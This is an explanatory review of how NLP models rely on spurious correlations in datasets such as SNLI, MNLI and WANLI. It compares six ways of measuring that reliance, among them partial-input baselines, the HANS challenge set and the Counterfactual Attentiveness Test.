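# How Much Models Rely on Spurious Correlations in Different Datasets and Tasks

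## What it means for a model to rely on a shortcut

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they relate. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from its dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country", the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and the label is contradiction.

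A model can reach the contradiction label by comparing the two sentences, since a man who is inspecting a uniform is not asleep. It can also reach it from the word "sleeping" alone, because most SNLI hypotheses with that word are contradictions. The two methods give different answers if the premise is changed to "A man naps on a park bench". The correct label is then entailment, but a model that relies only on the word still answers contradiction, as it would for any premise.

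Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how far single words give the label away. Their score for a word w and a label l is the share of the word's occurrences that come with that label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

SNLI has three labels in nearly equal numbers, so a word unrelated to the label should appear with each one about 33% of the time. But "sleeping" appears with the contradiction label in 88% of its 108 occurrences, "no" in 84% of its 31, and "Nobody" in all 52.

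A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in a dataset but is not part of the task. Researchers often call the feature a cue. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation in place of the intended solution, such as "answer contradiction if the hypothesis contains *sleeping*". Reliance is how much a model's predictions depend on a shortcut, so it is a property of the model rather than the data.

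Deciding whether a correlation is spurious takes some judgement. One dataset that Poliak and colleagues examined asks whether the participants in an event have certain properties, and a model that never saw the premise correctly classified experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient. They distinguish this kind of world knowledge from quirks of the data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, add that a cue does not make any single example wrong. "The man is sleeping" does contradict the premise about the uniform, but the sample as a whole has too many contradictions of one type.

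A model trained on a dataset that contains a cue does not necessarily use that cue, though people often assume it does. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a classifier trained on hypotheses alone can show that the hypotheses contain a cue, but a model that also reads the premises may have learned something else. Accuracy on the ordinary test set cannot show whether a model uses the cue either, because a cue that holds in the training data generally holds in the test data as well, so a model can reach the same answers with or without it.

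### Where shortcuts come from

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a general account that covers images as well as text. They classify decision rules by the data on which they work. Many rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. Shortcuts work on both, so they pass an ordinary test, in which researchers randomly split one collection into training and test parts. Shortcuts fail on data that differ systematically from the training set, while the intended solution still works.

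In their toy experiment, they trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. It had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the two classes in the training data, so nothing there marked the use of position as a mistake.

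Geirhos and colleagues argue that a shortcut requires both an opportunity in the data and a network that learns a rule using it. These opportunities often come from regularities in the world. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a model that detects grass will label most pictures of cows correctly but fail on a cow at the beach. In their view, making a dataset orders of magnitude larger does not remove such opportunities.

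The rule a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its data. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used position to separate the stars from the moons. Geirhos and colleagues list architecture as one of four influences, along with the training data, the loss function (the quantity that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure. Cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, tends to make a network stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. A large learning rate, which means large adjustments at each step of training, favours simple patterns that many examples share.

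*Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of work on language, draws the corresponding distinction between an architecture and a model, which is an architecture trained on a particular dataset. A systematic failure caused by biases in the training data may not occur when the same architecture is trained on other data, whereas a failure caused by the architecture will occur in every model that uses it.

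### Four tasks and the making of their datasets

NLI is a paired-input task, meaning that a model must relate two parts of the input to each other. An obvious shortcut in such tasks is to ignore one part. Elazar and colleagues compared models on four paired-input tasks: NLI, reading comprehension, paraphrase detection and vision-language reasoning. The cues in a dataset for such a task depend heavily on how people build it. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, trace many cues to assumptions in the task design and to underspecified instructions for annotators.

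SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, contains 570,152 sentence pairs. To build it, Bowman and colleagues showed about 2,500 crowdworkers photo captions without the photos. For each of these premises, a worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. People who have to invent many false captions will start to reuse a formula, and Poliak and colleagues think the word counts show this. Most of the photos show people doing something, so a worker could contradict almost any caption by writing that the person is asleep.

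Gururangan and colleagues call patterns like this annotation artifacts, and they found them for all three labels. One worker, given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, wrote that at least three people were there (entailment), that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral) and that she was not taking money for them (contradiction). Workers typically made entailed sentences vaguer, added a purpose or cause to neutral ones, and used negation to write contradictions. Length was also a cue, since half of all hypotheses with twelve or more words and punctuation marks were labelled neutral. The instructions may have contributed to these patterns. Their worked example described two running dogs as "animals outdoors" in the true caption and as puppies running "to catch a stick" in the possible one, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among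 the words most closely tied to entailment in the finished corpus.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, or Multi-Genre NLI, to cover more varied language. The dataset has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including government reports, fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. But the writing task was almost unchanged, and negation remained an easy way to contradict a premise. One worker contradicted a rambling telephone remark about something funny with "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all". Researchers are still working on the artifacts in SNLI and MNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, proposes a training method to reduce them.

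The RTE datasets are older and far smaller. They come from the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, which began in the mid-2000s. Bowman and colleagues describe the datasets as generally high-quality and hand-labelled, with fewer than a thousand examples each. The version that Elazar and colleagues use has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had a language model, rather than crowdworkers, write the first draft of each example. They started with the MNLI pairs on which a model's confidence in the right label had swung most during training. They grouped each with the four most similar pairs that had the same label and prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 to write new pairs on the same pattern. An automatic filter kept the half of the output on which the MNLI model's predictions were least stable. Two crowdworkers then labelled each pair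 and could revise or discard it, though revised pairs make up only 3.54% of the final 107,885 examples. According to Liu and colleagues' analysis, WANLI has fewer of the known spurious correlations than MNLI.

Cues can also come from sources other than crowdworkers' free writing. Poliak and colleagues found that ungrammatical hypotheses were a likely cue in a dataset whose makers had replaced single words automatically, since a bad replacement often produces both a broken sentence and the label "not entailed". But in a dataset where people judged hypotheses adapted from existing captions, they found that even the most predictive words mostly score between 0.5 and 0.67.

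In **reading comprehension**, the model is given a passage and a question, and has to find the answer in the passage or report that there is none. In a NewsQA example from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), an article reports that a court in northern India has acquitted a wealthy businessman, and the question is "Who was acquitted?"

*NewsQA* (2016) introduced a dataset of 119,633 questions that crowdworkers wrote about 12,744 CNN articles. The crowdworkers saw only the title and a short summary of each article, which, as *MCScript* (2018) explains, was meant to prevent them from repeating the text literally. Someone who has not read an article can easily ask about something it leaves out, and some of the questions in NewsQA have no answer.

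SQuAD 2.0 deliberately includes unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, were dissatisfied with datasets that had none or had machine-made ones that were easy to spot. They gave crowdworkers articles from the first version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and had them write questions that look answerable but are not. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports 53,775 of these questions. DuoRC was built from two versions of each film plot. Crowdworkers wrote questions from one version, and others looked for the answers in the second, which did not always contain them.

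In paraphrase detection, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) pairs questions that users posted on Quora. Its non-paraphrases typically differ in wording as well as meaning, so the number of shared words helps predict the label. PAWS was built to address this weakness. Its sentence pairs, created by swapping words within sentences and by rewording them with machine translation, share most of their words whether or not they agree in meaning. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but differ in meaning.

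Vision-language reasoning tasks combine images with text. VQA 2.0 pairs an image with a question such as "What color are this person's shoes?" In the first version of the dataset, many questions had one very common answer, so a model could guess without the image. The second version was therefore built by looking for a similar image that gives the same question a different answer. NLVR2 pairs two photographs with a statement, such as "There is a smartphone in the right image", and the model judges whether the statement is true. Crowdworkers wrote each statement to be true of some pairs of photographs and false of others.

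All ten datasets have a default label, which applies when the two parts of an input are unrelated. It is "neutral" in NLI datasets with three labels and "non-entailment" in those with two, "not a paraphrase" in QQP and PAWS, "no answer" in reading comprehension and VQA 2.0, and "false" in NLVR2.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and in-context learning

Most language models in this literature learn in two stages. In pre-training, which is not specific to any task, a network adjusts its parameters on a very large body of text, usually by filling in missing words or predicting the next one. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as the 392,702 training pairs of MNLI. During fine-tuning, a model can pick up cues specific to that dataset.

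The models in a family share an architecture and a pre-training recipe but differ in size. BERT, RoBERTa and T5 are families, and Elazar and colleagues tested a "base" and a "large" version of each. Families can differ only slightly. The original T5 had supervised training on several language tasks after its pre-training, version 1.1 had only the pre-training, and Flan-T5 is a T5 with further training on 1,836 tasks that come with instructions. So a claim that "the model" is responsible for a shortcut could refer to the architecture, the size, the pre-training or later training.

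In-context learning skips the second stage, fine-tuning. The user writes a prompt containing an instruction and often a few solved examples, and the model answers without any change to its parameters. Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 between zero and three examples of each label. A model used this way has not been fine-tuned on thousands of MNLI pairs, so if it uses an MNLI cue, it must have learned the cue from the prompt or from its earlier training, which may have included MNLI itself.

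Some researchers, including Elazar and colleagues, hold that how much a model relies on shortcuts depends mainly on the dataset, while others hold that it depends mainly on the model and its training. The answer may also depend on how one measures reliance.

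## How reliance on a shortcut is measured

Researchers mainly use six measures to study shortcuts in paired-input tasks. The partial-input baseline tests the dataset by measuring how well labels can be predicted from only part of the input, while the other five measure how a particular model behaves. All six are percentages, but a high percentage is good on some measures and bad on others.

### The partial-input baseline

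A partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested on only one part of the input. To build one, researchers choose which part to keep, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*). In NLI, they usually keep the hypothesis, which gives a hypothesis-only model.

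The model's accuracy means little until one compares it with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label:

gain = accuracy of the partial-input model − accuracy of the majority baseline

The first hypothesis-only results for SNLI and MNLI came out in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that represents a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words. Without the premises, it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, 32.7 points above the majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI, it reached 53.9% on pairs from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on pairs from other genres, with majority baselines just over 35% for both. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

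Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and one of them shows why subtracting the majority baseline matters. On Add-one RTE, a dataset about adding adjectives to nouns, the model scored 85.27%, higher than its score on SNLI. But the majority baseline was also 85.27%, so the model gained no accuracy from the hypotheses. It beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. On the dataset about the properties of participants in an event, it scored 86.57%, above the best previously reported result of 80.6%.

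Reading comprehension needs a different set-up, because a model that picks its answer out of a passage can't be tested without one. For their question-only models, Elazar and colleagues inserted the candidate answer at a random position in a random passage from elsewhere in the dataset. A high score therefore means that a model can find text that fits the question even when the rest of the passage is about something else.

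A large gain from a partial-input baseline is evidence that the data contain cues, but not that a model given the full input uses them. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare the baseline to a person taught from examples that contain cues. A person who never sees the premises has to learn the cues, but might learn the task properly if given the full examples. Schlegel and colleagues point out in their survey that the gain also does not identify the cue.

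A hypothesis-only model's small gain over chance is also easy to misread, because the dataset can still contain a shortcut that involves the premise. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by copying every SNLI example three times, giving each copy a different label, and replacing its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this data because it receives the same sentence with three conflicting labels, but a full-input model can get the answer from the premise.

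A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so a second version of the dataset puts a code word in each sentence. If the premise contains code word A, the label is entailment when the hypothesis contains B, contradiction when it contains F, and neutral when it contains D. Neither word alone reveals the label, so the premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines both fail, although the dataset is trivial for a model that reads both sentences.

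They found a milder case in the real SNLI. A classifier based on BERT scored 88.28% with the full input and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. For instance, the classifier needed the noun "camera" to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. Children near cameras in the training captions are usually smiling, so "camera" and "crying" together suggest a contradiction, even though neither word is enough by itself.

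### Withholding part of the input from a full-input model

To learn about a full-input model, one could train it normally and withhold part of the input only during the test. An NLI model would receive a hypothesis without a premise, and the researcher would count how often it gave the same answer as it had with both:

agreement = unchanged predictions / all test examples

High agreement would suggest that the model did not need the premise. On a vision-language benchmark, one can instead report text-only accuracy, which is the accuracy without the image or video.

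Elazar and colleagues considered and rejected this method. A model trained on pairs of sentences has never received a hypothesis by itself, so its answer may reflect how it responds to unfamiliar input, whether or not the answer changes.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this problem with a simple example. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests how much the model depends on a word by replacing it with a placeholder. Every test input is now the same placeholder, which never appeared in that training. The model cannot have learned from the data how to classify it, so its answer depends largely on its design and random initialization.

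Hase and colleagues object to reading the fall in accuracy after words are removed as a description of what the model learned, because part of the fall comes from the random starting point. According to them, the usual objection is that the fall could come from either the lost information or the unfamiliar input. They think this is slightly off, because for one trained model, removing the words certainly caused the change.

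One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with the same information missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) does this by removing a set share of the input features from the training and test images, training the same architecture again from random starting values, and measuring the new accuracy. The test images are then no longer unfamiliar to the model, but the retrained model is not the one under study, as the paper acknowledges. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) adds that conclusions about the retrained model might not hold for the original. If the missing information is the whole premise, retraining produces a hypothesis-only baseline.

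Hase and colleagues instead include incomplete inputs in training from the start. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy that has at least half of its words removed but keeps the original label. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. This method works only for models that have not yet been trained. It may also be a poor fit for research on shortcuts, because training on incomplete examples encourages the model to learn whatever cues are left in them.

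### Challenge sets

A challenge set consists of examples on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. Models are scored on ordinary accuracy, and a low score is a sign that a model relies on the shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known challenge set for NLI. HANS targets three related shortcuts. The broadest is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The two narrower ones are to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and when it is a complete grammatical unit within the premise.

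Take this item from HANS:

- Premise: "The doctor was paid by the actor."
- Hypothesis: "The doctor paid the actor."

Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so a model that relies on the shortcut predicts "entailment". But the money goes from the actor to the doctor in the premise and from the doctor to the actor in the hypothesis, so the correct label is non-entailment.

HANS also contains items on which the shortcut works, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" followed by "The actor advised the lawyer". For each of the three shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates that support it and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in total. The two halves need separate scores because a model that always follows the shortcut gets 100% on one half and 0% on the other, and the average of 50% would look like guessing.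 The four models they trained on MNLI in 2019 mostly scored below 10% on the half where the shortcuts fail.

Scores far below chance are more informative than scores near it. A model that guesses because the sentences are too difficult should still be right about half the time, whereas a model that scores near zero is consistently giving the wrong answer.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether a non-entailed item is neutral or contradictory. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. A model trained on MNLI still chooses among three labels, and the researchers count "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. They also tried to remove other reasons for failure by avoiding implausible sentences such as "The book read the student" and using only verbs that appear at least 50 times in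 the MNLI training set in each construction the test requires.

These controls cannot exclude every other explanation. All the hypotheses in HANS consist of words from their premises, so a model that answers "entailment" to all of them might be reacting to this overlap or to something else the templates have in common. McCoy and colleagues say only that the models behaved as one would expect if they had adopted the shortcuts. They add that the architecture, the training data or both could be at fault. A challenge set also covers only the shortcuts its makers thought of. Because its examples are unlike those in the original dataset, a model's score on it does not measure how many of the model's predictions on that dataset depend on the shortcut.

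### The shortcut drop

To measure the shortcut drop, researchers split the ordinary test set by whether a cue solves each example. Gururangan and colleagues did an early version of this in 2018, calling SNLI examples "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got them right and "hard" if it didn't. The Decomposable Attention Model, a full-input model of that time, scored 92.4% on the easy examples and 69.4% on the hard ones.

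Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a procedure for testing individual cues in question answering in *Think Twice*. They first write a short program that measures the cue in every example. To test whether models rely on answers being close to words from the question, for instance, the program counts the words between the correct answer and the nearest question word. They then split the examples into two groups at a threshold and compare the model's results on each, choosing the threshold that makes the difference largest.

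A difference between two groups can arise by chance, so the measurement uses 100 random samples of 800 examples from each group, each scored separately. The measured difference is the low end of the better group's scores (the 2.5th percentile) minus the high end of the worse group's (the 97.5th percentile), or zero if the ranges overlap.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, describe the result as a relative fall in accuracy:

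shortcut drop = (accuracy where the cue works − accuracy where it does not) / accuracy where the cue works

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly where the cue works and 81% where it does not. The plain difference is 9 points, and the relative drop is (90 − 81) / 90, or 10%. If the accuracies were 50% and 41%, the plain difference would be the same, but the relative drop would be 18%. *Think Twice* gives an algorithm that computes the plain difference, and Štefánik and colleagues used the code released with that paper, so it is worth checking which quantity a published figure represents.

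Some of the drop may occur because the examples that a cue does not solve are harder, rather than because the model relies on the cue. Questions with long answers, for example, could be difficult for people too. Mikula and colleagues estimate this difference in difficulty by treating human annotators as models. Three people had answered each question in SQuAD's validation set, so the researchers could compare the annotators' answers with one another, both on the questions that the cue solves and on those it does not. They regard a reduction in a model's drop as meaningful only until it reaches the drop found for humans.

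A model's drop can also shrink because the model gets worse on the questions that the cue solves. If the model in the invented example fell from 90% to 82% on those questions and stayed at 81% on the others, its drop would be only about 1%, though it would not have improved on either group. Mikula and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the group where the model does worse. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, makes a similar point about scores on hard examples alone. Such scores count the cases that a model gets right and a simple rule gets wrong, but leave out those that the rule gets right and the model gets wrong.

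To use this procedure, someone must first identify the cue and find a way to compute it. Even then, Mikula and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound, because another threshold might reveal a larger difference.

### Hand-edited counterfactual pairs

The shortcut drop compares separate examples, which may differ in more than the cue. A counterfactual pair avoids this by keeping one part of an example and changing the other part so that the correct label changes. Srikanth and Rudinger wrote 600 such pairs by hand, half from SNLI and half from δ-SNLI, a related dataset in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

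They began with examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these probably contained cues. In one SNLI example, the premise has a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", is labelled a contradiction. They rewrote the premise so that the ox was carrying the girl through the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still answer "contradiction".

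One researcher wrote 50 edits for each of the six ways to change one of the three SNLI labels into another, and a second labelled the results without seeing the original or the intended label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI. To check that the edits had not added obvious new cues, they tested a word-counting model that saw the full input. It got only 16% of the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% of the δ-SNLI examples right.

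The measure is accuracy on the edited examples:

accuracy after editing = examples given the new correct label / all edited examples

With three labels, predicting the new label correctly is a stricter test than noticing the edit. The RoBERTa model tested in 2022 got only 42% right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The other 58% could include examples where it kept its old answer, which would point to a shortcut, and examples where it switched to "contradiction", which would mean it had read the new premise but misunderstood it.

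*Auditing Failure Attribution* edits a cue while keeping the correct answer the same, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger instead keep the cue and change what the correct answer depends on. Their edits can show that a model takes the premise into account, even if no one has identified the cue in the hypothesis. Making these edits is laborious, which limits the number of examples and datasets that researchers can cover.

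### The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test

In the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (CAT), Elazar and colleagues replace the hand-written premise with a random one from another example. They assume that the two sentences in the new pair are almost always unrelated, so the correct label is the default, which is "neutral" in MNLI.

The test starts with the model's predictions on a development set, which is labelled data kept out of training. Pairs that the model labels neutral are set aside, because a random premise would not be expected to change that answer. For each remaining pair, the researchers keep the hypothesis, replace the premise with one from a random example in the same set, and run the model again. They do this five times per pair and count how often the prediction changes:

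attentiveness = changed predictions / all swaps

Suppose a model gives 60 non-neutral predictions, and each is tested with five premise swaps, for a total of 300. If its prediction changes in 222 of them, its attentiveness to the premise is 222 / 300, or 74%. In the other 78 swaps, the model gives the same answer with an unrelated premise, which suggests that it is relying on the hypothesis. The same procedure can test attentiveness to the hypothesis, or to the image or question in a vision-language task.

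CAT needs only a dataset and the model's outputs, so nobody has to identify a cue beforehand. The model always receives a full pair of ordinary sentences from the dataset, and only their combination is unusual.

Elazar and colleagues sometimes describe the score as the share of predictions that change, and sometimes as accuracy on the swapped pairs, for which the correct answer is the default label. With two labels these are the same, because any change from "entailment" is to "non-entailment". With three labels they can differ. If 12 of the 222 changes in the invented example went from "entailment" to "contradiction", the share of changes would still be 74%, but the accuracy would be 210 / 300, or 70%.

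To check that random pairs are unrelated, the researchers examined 50 swapped examples from each dataset by hand to see whether the model's original label had become wrong. The label was wrong in every example from MNLI, WANLI, RTE, QQP, PAWS and DuoRC, 98% of those from SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA, 96% from NLVR2, and 92% from VQA 2.0. All four failures in VQA 2.0 were among the 25 examples with a swapped image, and most were yes/no questions whose answer was still "no" for the new image. Judging by that small sample, a model that used the images perfectly would score about 84% on image swaps.

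SNLI did worse, and Elazar and colleagues dropped it. They found that "neutral" was the correct label for only 70% of 50 swapped pairs. SNLI's captions describe a narrow range of subjects, such as men, women, boys and dogs, and its annotators generally assumed that both sentences described the same person. One swap paired a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard with a hypothesis about a person walking over rough ground with a big bag. The researchers labelled this pair a contradiction. The hypothesis was originally labelled "entailment", so the correct label did change, but not to "neutral". The other datasets scored 92% to 100% on a looser check, which was whether the correct label had changed at all, and SNLI might have scored higher on that check too.

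CAT can't detect reliance on a shortcut in the predictions it sets aside. Long hypotheses in SNLI tend to be neutral, and a model that labelled pairs neutral based on a cue like length, without using the premise, could still get a high score. The selection also means that each model is tested on a slightly different set of pairs. Elazar and colleagues repeated the NLI test on pairs for which the models had made the same original prediction, and found similar trends.

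A model with high attentiveness can still rely on a shortcut that uses both parts of the input. Random pairs share few words, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap will usually change its answer after a swap. It could score almost 100% on CAT but fail on HANS. CAT also gives no meaningful score for a model that has not learned the task and always predicts the same label. Elazar and colleagues advise reporting attentiveness together with ordinary accuracy.

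| Measure | Procedure | Sign of a shortcut | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Train and test a new model on one part of the input | Accuracy well above the majority baseline | Measures cues in the data, not their use by a full-input model |
| Withholding a part | Remove one part when testing a full-input model | Predictions stay the same | The input is unlike anything in the training data |
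| Challenge set | Test on examples where a known shortcut fails | Low accuracy, especially below chance | Covers only known shortcuts, and failures can have other causes |
| Shortcut drop | Split the test set by whether a cue solves the example | Large relative fall in accuracy | Some examples are harder for reasons unrelated to the cue |
| Hand-edited counterfactual pairs | Rewrite one part so that the correct label changes | Low accuracy, with the old label kept | Requires a lot of manual work, so test sets are small |
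| CAT | Swap one part for a random one where the prediction is not the default label | Low attentiveness | Leaves out default predictions and misses word-overlap shortcuts |

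## The case that the dataset decides

The main evidence that reliance depends on the dataset comes from Elazar and colleagues, who ran the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (CAT) on twelve fine-tuned text models and eight datasets in 2023. They concluded that reliance on cues in one part of the input is "mainly data-dependent". All twelve models had far lower CAT scores on MNLI than on most of the other datasets.

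The twelve models are the base and large versions of six families: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, T5, T5 version 1.1 and Flan-T5. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each dataset for ten passes through the training data. A low score means a model often kept its answer after the researchers replaced one part of the input with a random one.

The table below gives the range of scores on each dataset. The last column gives the mean score of the ten models that have a score on all eight datasets.

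| Dataset | Task | Models with a score | Lowest attentiveness (%) | Highest attentiveness (%) | Mean of ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | NLI | 12 | 46.9 | 81.8 | 74.1 |
| WANLI | NLI | 11 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| RTE | NLI | 10 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| QQP | Paraphrase detection | 12 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase detection | 10 | 78.7 | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 12 | 97.6 | 99.5 | 98.6 |
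| DuoRC | Reading comprehension | 12 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 97.6 |
| NewsQA | Reading comprehension | 12 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

The missing scores all belong to the two T5-1.1 models. Elazar and colleagues left out any model whose ordinary accuracy was not significantly better than chance, such as T5-1.1-large on RTE. That rule does not explain the missing score for T5-1.1-large on PAWS, where they report an accuracy of 92.6%.

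On six of the eight datasets, every model with a score reached at least 96.5%. On MNLI, the ten models kept their original answer after about one swap in four. The lowest MNLI score, 46.9%, comes from T5-1.1-base, which had not learned the task well. Its ordinary accuracy was 60.9%, while the other eleven models were between 83.5% and 91.3%. The other MNLI scores range from 64.3% to 81.8%. PAWS is the only other dataset with a wide spread of scores, because BERT-large and both RoBERTa models scored far below the rest.

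### The same models on MNLI and WANLI

MNLI and WANLI are the most closely matched datasets in the table. They have the same task and the same three labels, and GPT-3 wrote the WANLI pairs using MNLI pairs as patterns. All eleven models with scores on both datasets are more attentive on WANLI. The gap averages 24.8 points, ranging from 17.7 for T5-base and Flan-T5-base to 35.5 for BERT-large.

These gaps are large compared with the differences between models. On MNLI, the most and least attentive of the ten models with complete scores are 17.5 points apart. The attentiveness of each of the ten differs by more than that between training on MNLI and training on WANLI.

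An obvious explanation is that hypotheses in WANLI reveal less about the label. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2022 with fastText, the word-based classifier that Gururangan and colleagues had used on SNLI. They gave WANLI equal numbers of each label and cut MNLI to the same size. Given only the hypotheses, the classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MNLI, where chance is about 33%. Elazar and colleagues found a wider difference with stronger models. Their best hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline by 26.3 points on MNLI and 7.4 points on WANLI.

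Some of this difference probably arises because WANLI's workers mostly labelled finished sentence pairs instead of writing sentences to fit a label. In pilot studies, Liu and colleagues found that annotators who revised the pairs too freely often reintroduced artifacts known from earlier NLI datasets.

Having a machine write the text does not by itself remove the cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on three NLI datasets written by language models. These classifiers did much better on the other machine-written datasets than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models produce similar cues. WANLI's weaker cues could instead come from the automatic filtering or the human labelling. Liu and colleagues could not afford to rebuild the dataset with steps left out, so they do not know which step mattered.

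WANLI also has cues of its own. Words such as "second" and "was" are associated with particular labels, and "not" and "no" still are. A classifier given only the premises scored 42.9%, slightly more than the one given only the hypotheses. In MNLI, the premise alone can't predict the label, because each premise appears with all three labels. For the text datasets, Elazar and colleagues report results from swapping one part of the input, which in NLI is the premise. A score of 99% on WANLI therefore means that the models almost always use the premise, but they might still make too little use of the hypothesis.

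The difference between the two datasets also appears on challenge sets. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each dataset and tested it on HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts. The model scored 78.1% after training on MNLI and 89.3% after training on WANLI, although WANLI is about a quarter of the size. On Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool existing models, accuracy was 32.4% with MNLI training and 41.1% with WANLI training.

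Training on MNLI and WANLI together gave 82.0% on HANS, which is worse than training on WANLI alone. This would be expected if the model were learning something unhelpful from the MNLI examples. But overall accuracy does not separate the half of HANS where the shortcuts work from the half where they fail. Liu and colleagues also chose the WANLI examples using a RoBERTa-large model trained on MNLI, so RoBERTa-large may benefit more from them than other models would.

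### Adding swapped pairs to the training data

MNLI and WANLI differ in size, wording and label balance as well as in their cues. Elazar and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment by adding examples to the original MNLI training set. For every pair labelled entailment or contradiction, they combined the hypothesis with a random premise from the training data and labelled the new pair neutral. A hypothesis such as "No one noticed", which would normally be labelled contradiction, now also appeared in a neutral pair with an unrelated premise.

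With equal numbers of the three labels, this makes the training set about two-thirds larger. The researchers fine-tuned T5-large on it and repeated the test:

| Training data for T5-large | Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 89.3 | 71.5 |
| MNLI with swapped pairs added | 89.3 | 99.7 |

Both runs used the same architecture, size and pre-training. Changing the data was enough to stop T5-large from failing this test, whatever had made it ignore premises on MNLI. The unchanged accuracy also shows that the model could do well on MNLI without ignoring premises.

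Still, the added examples have exactly the same form as the test examples. The model could have learned to answer "neutral" whenever two sentences are unrelated, while still treating the word "no" as a sign of contradiction whenever they are about the same thing. CAT cannot rule this out. Srikanth and Rudinger's hand-edited pairs would provide a more informative test, because their edited premises still concern the same people and events as the hypotheses. The experiment also covers only one fine-tuned model and one dataset.

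The added pairs also change the balance of labels. If a third of the original examples are neutral, the additions raise that share to about 60%, which favors "neutral" as the answer when the model is uncertain. Elazar and colleagues included a control for this shift when they tried the method on GPT-3 prompts, but they report no such control for T5-large.

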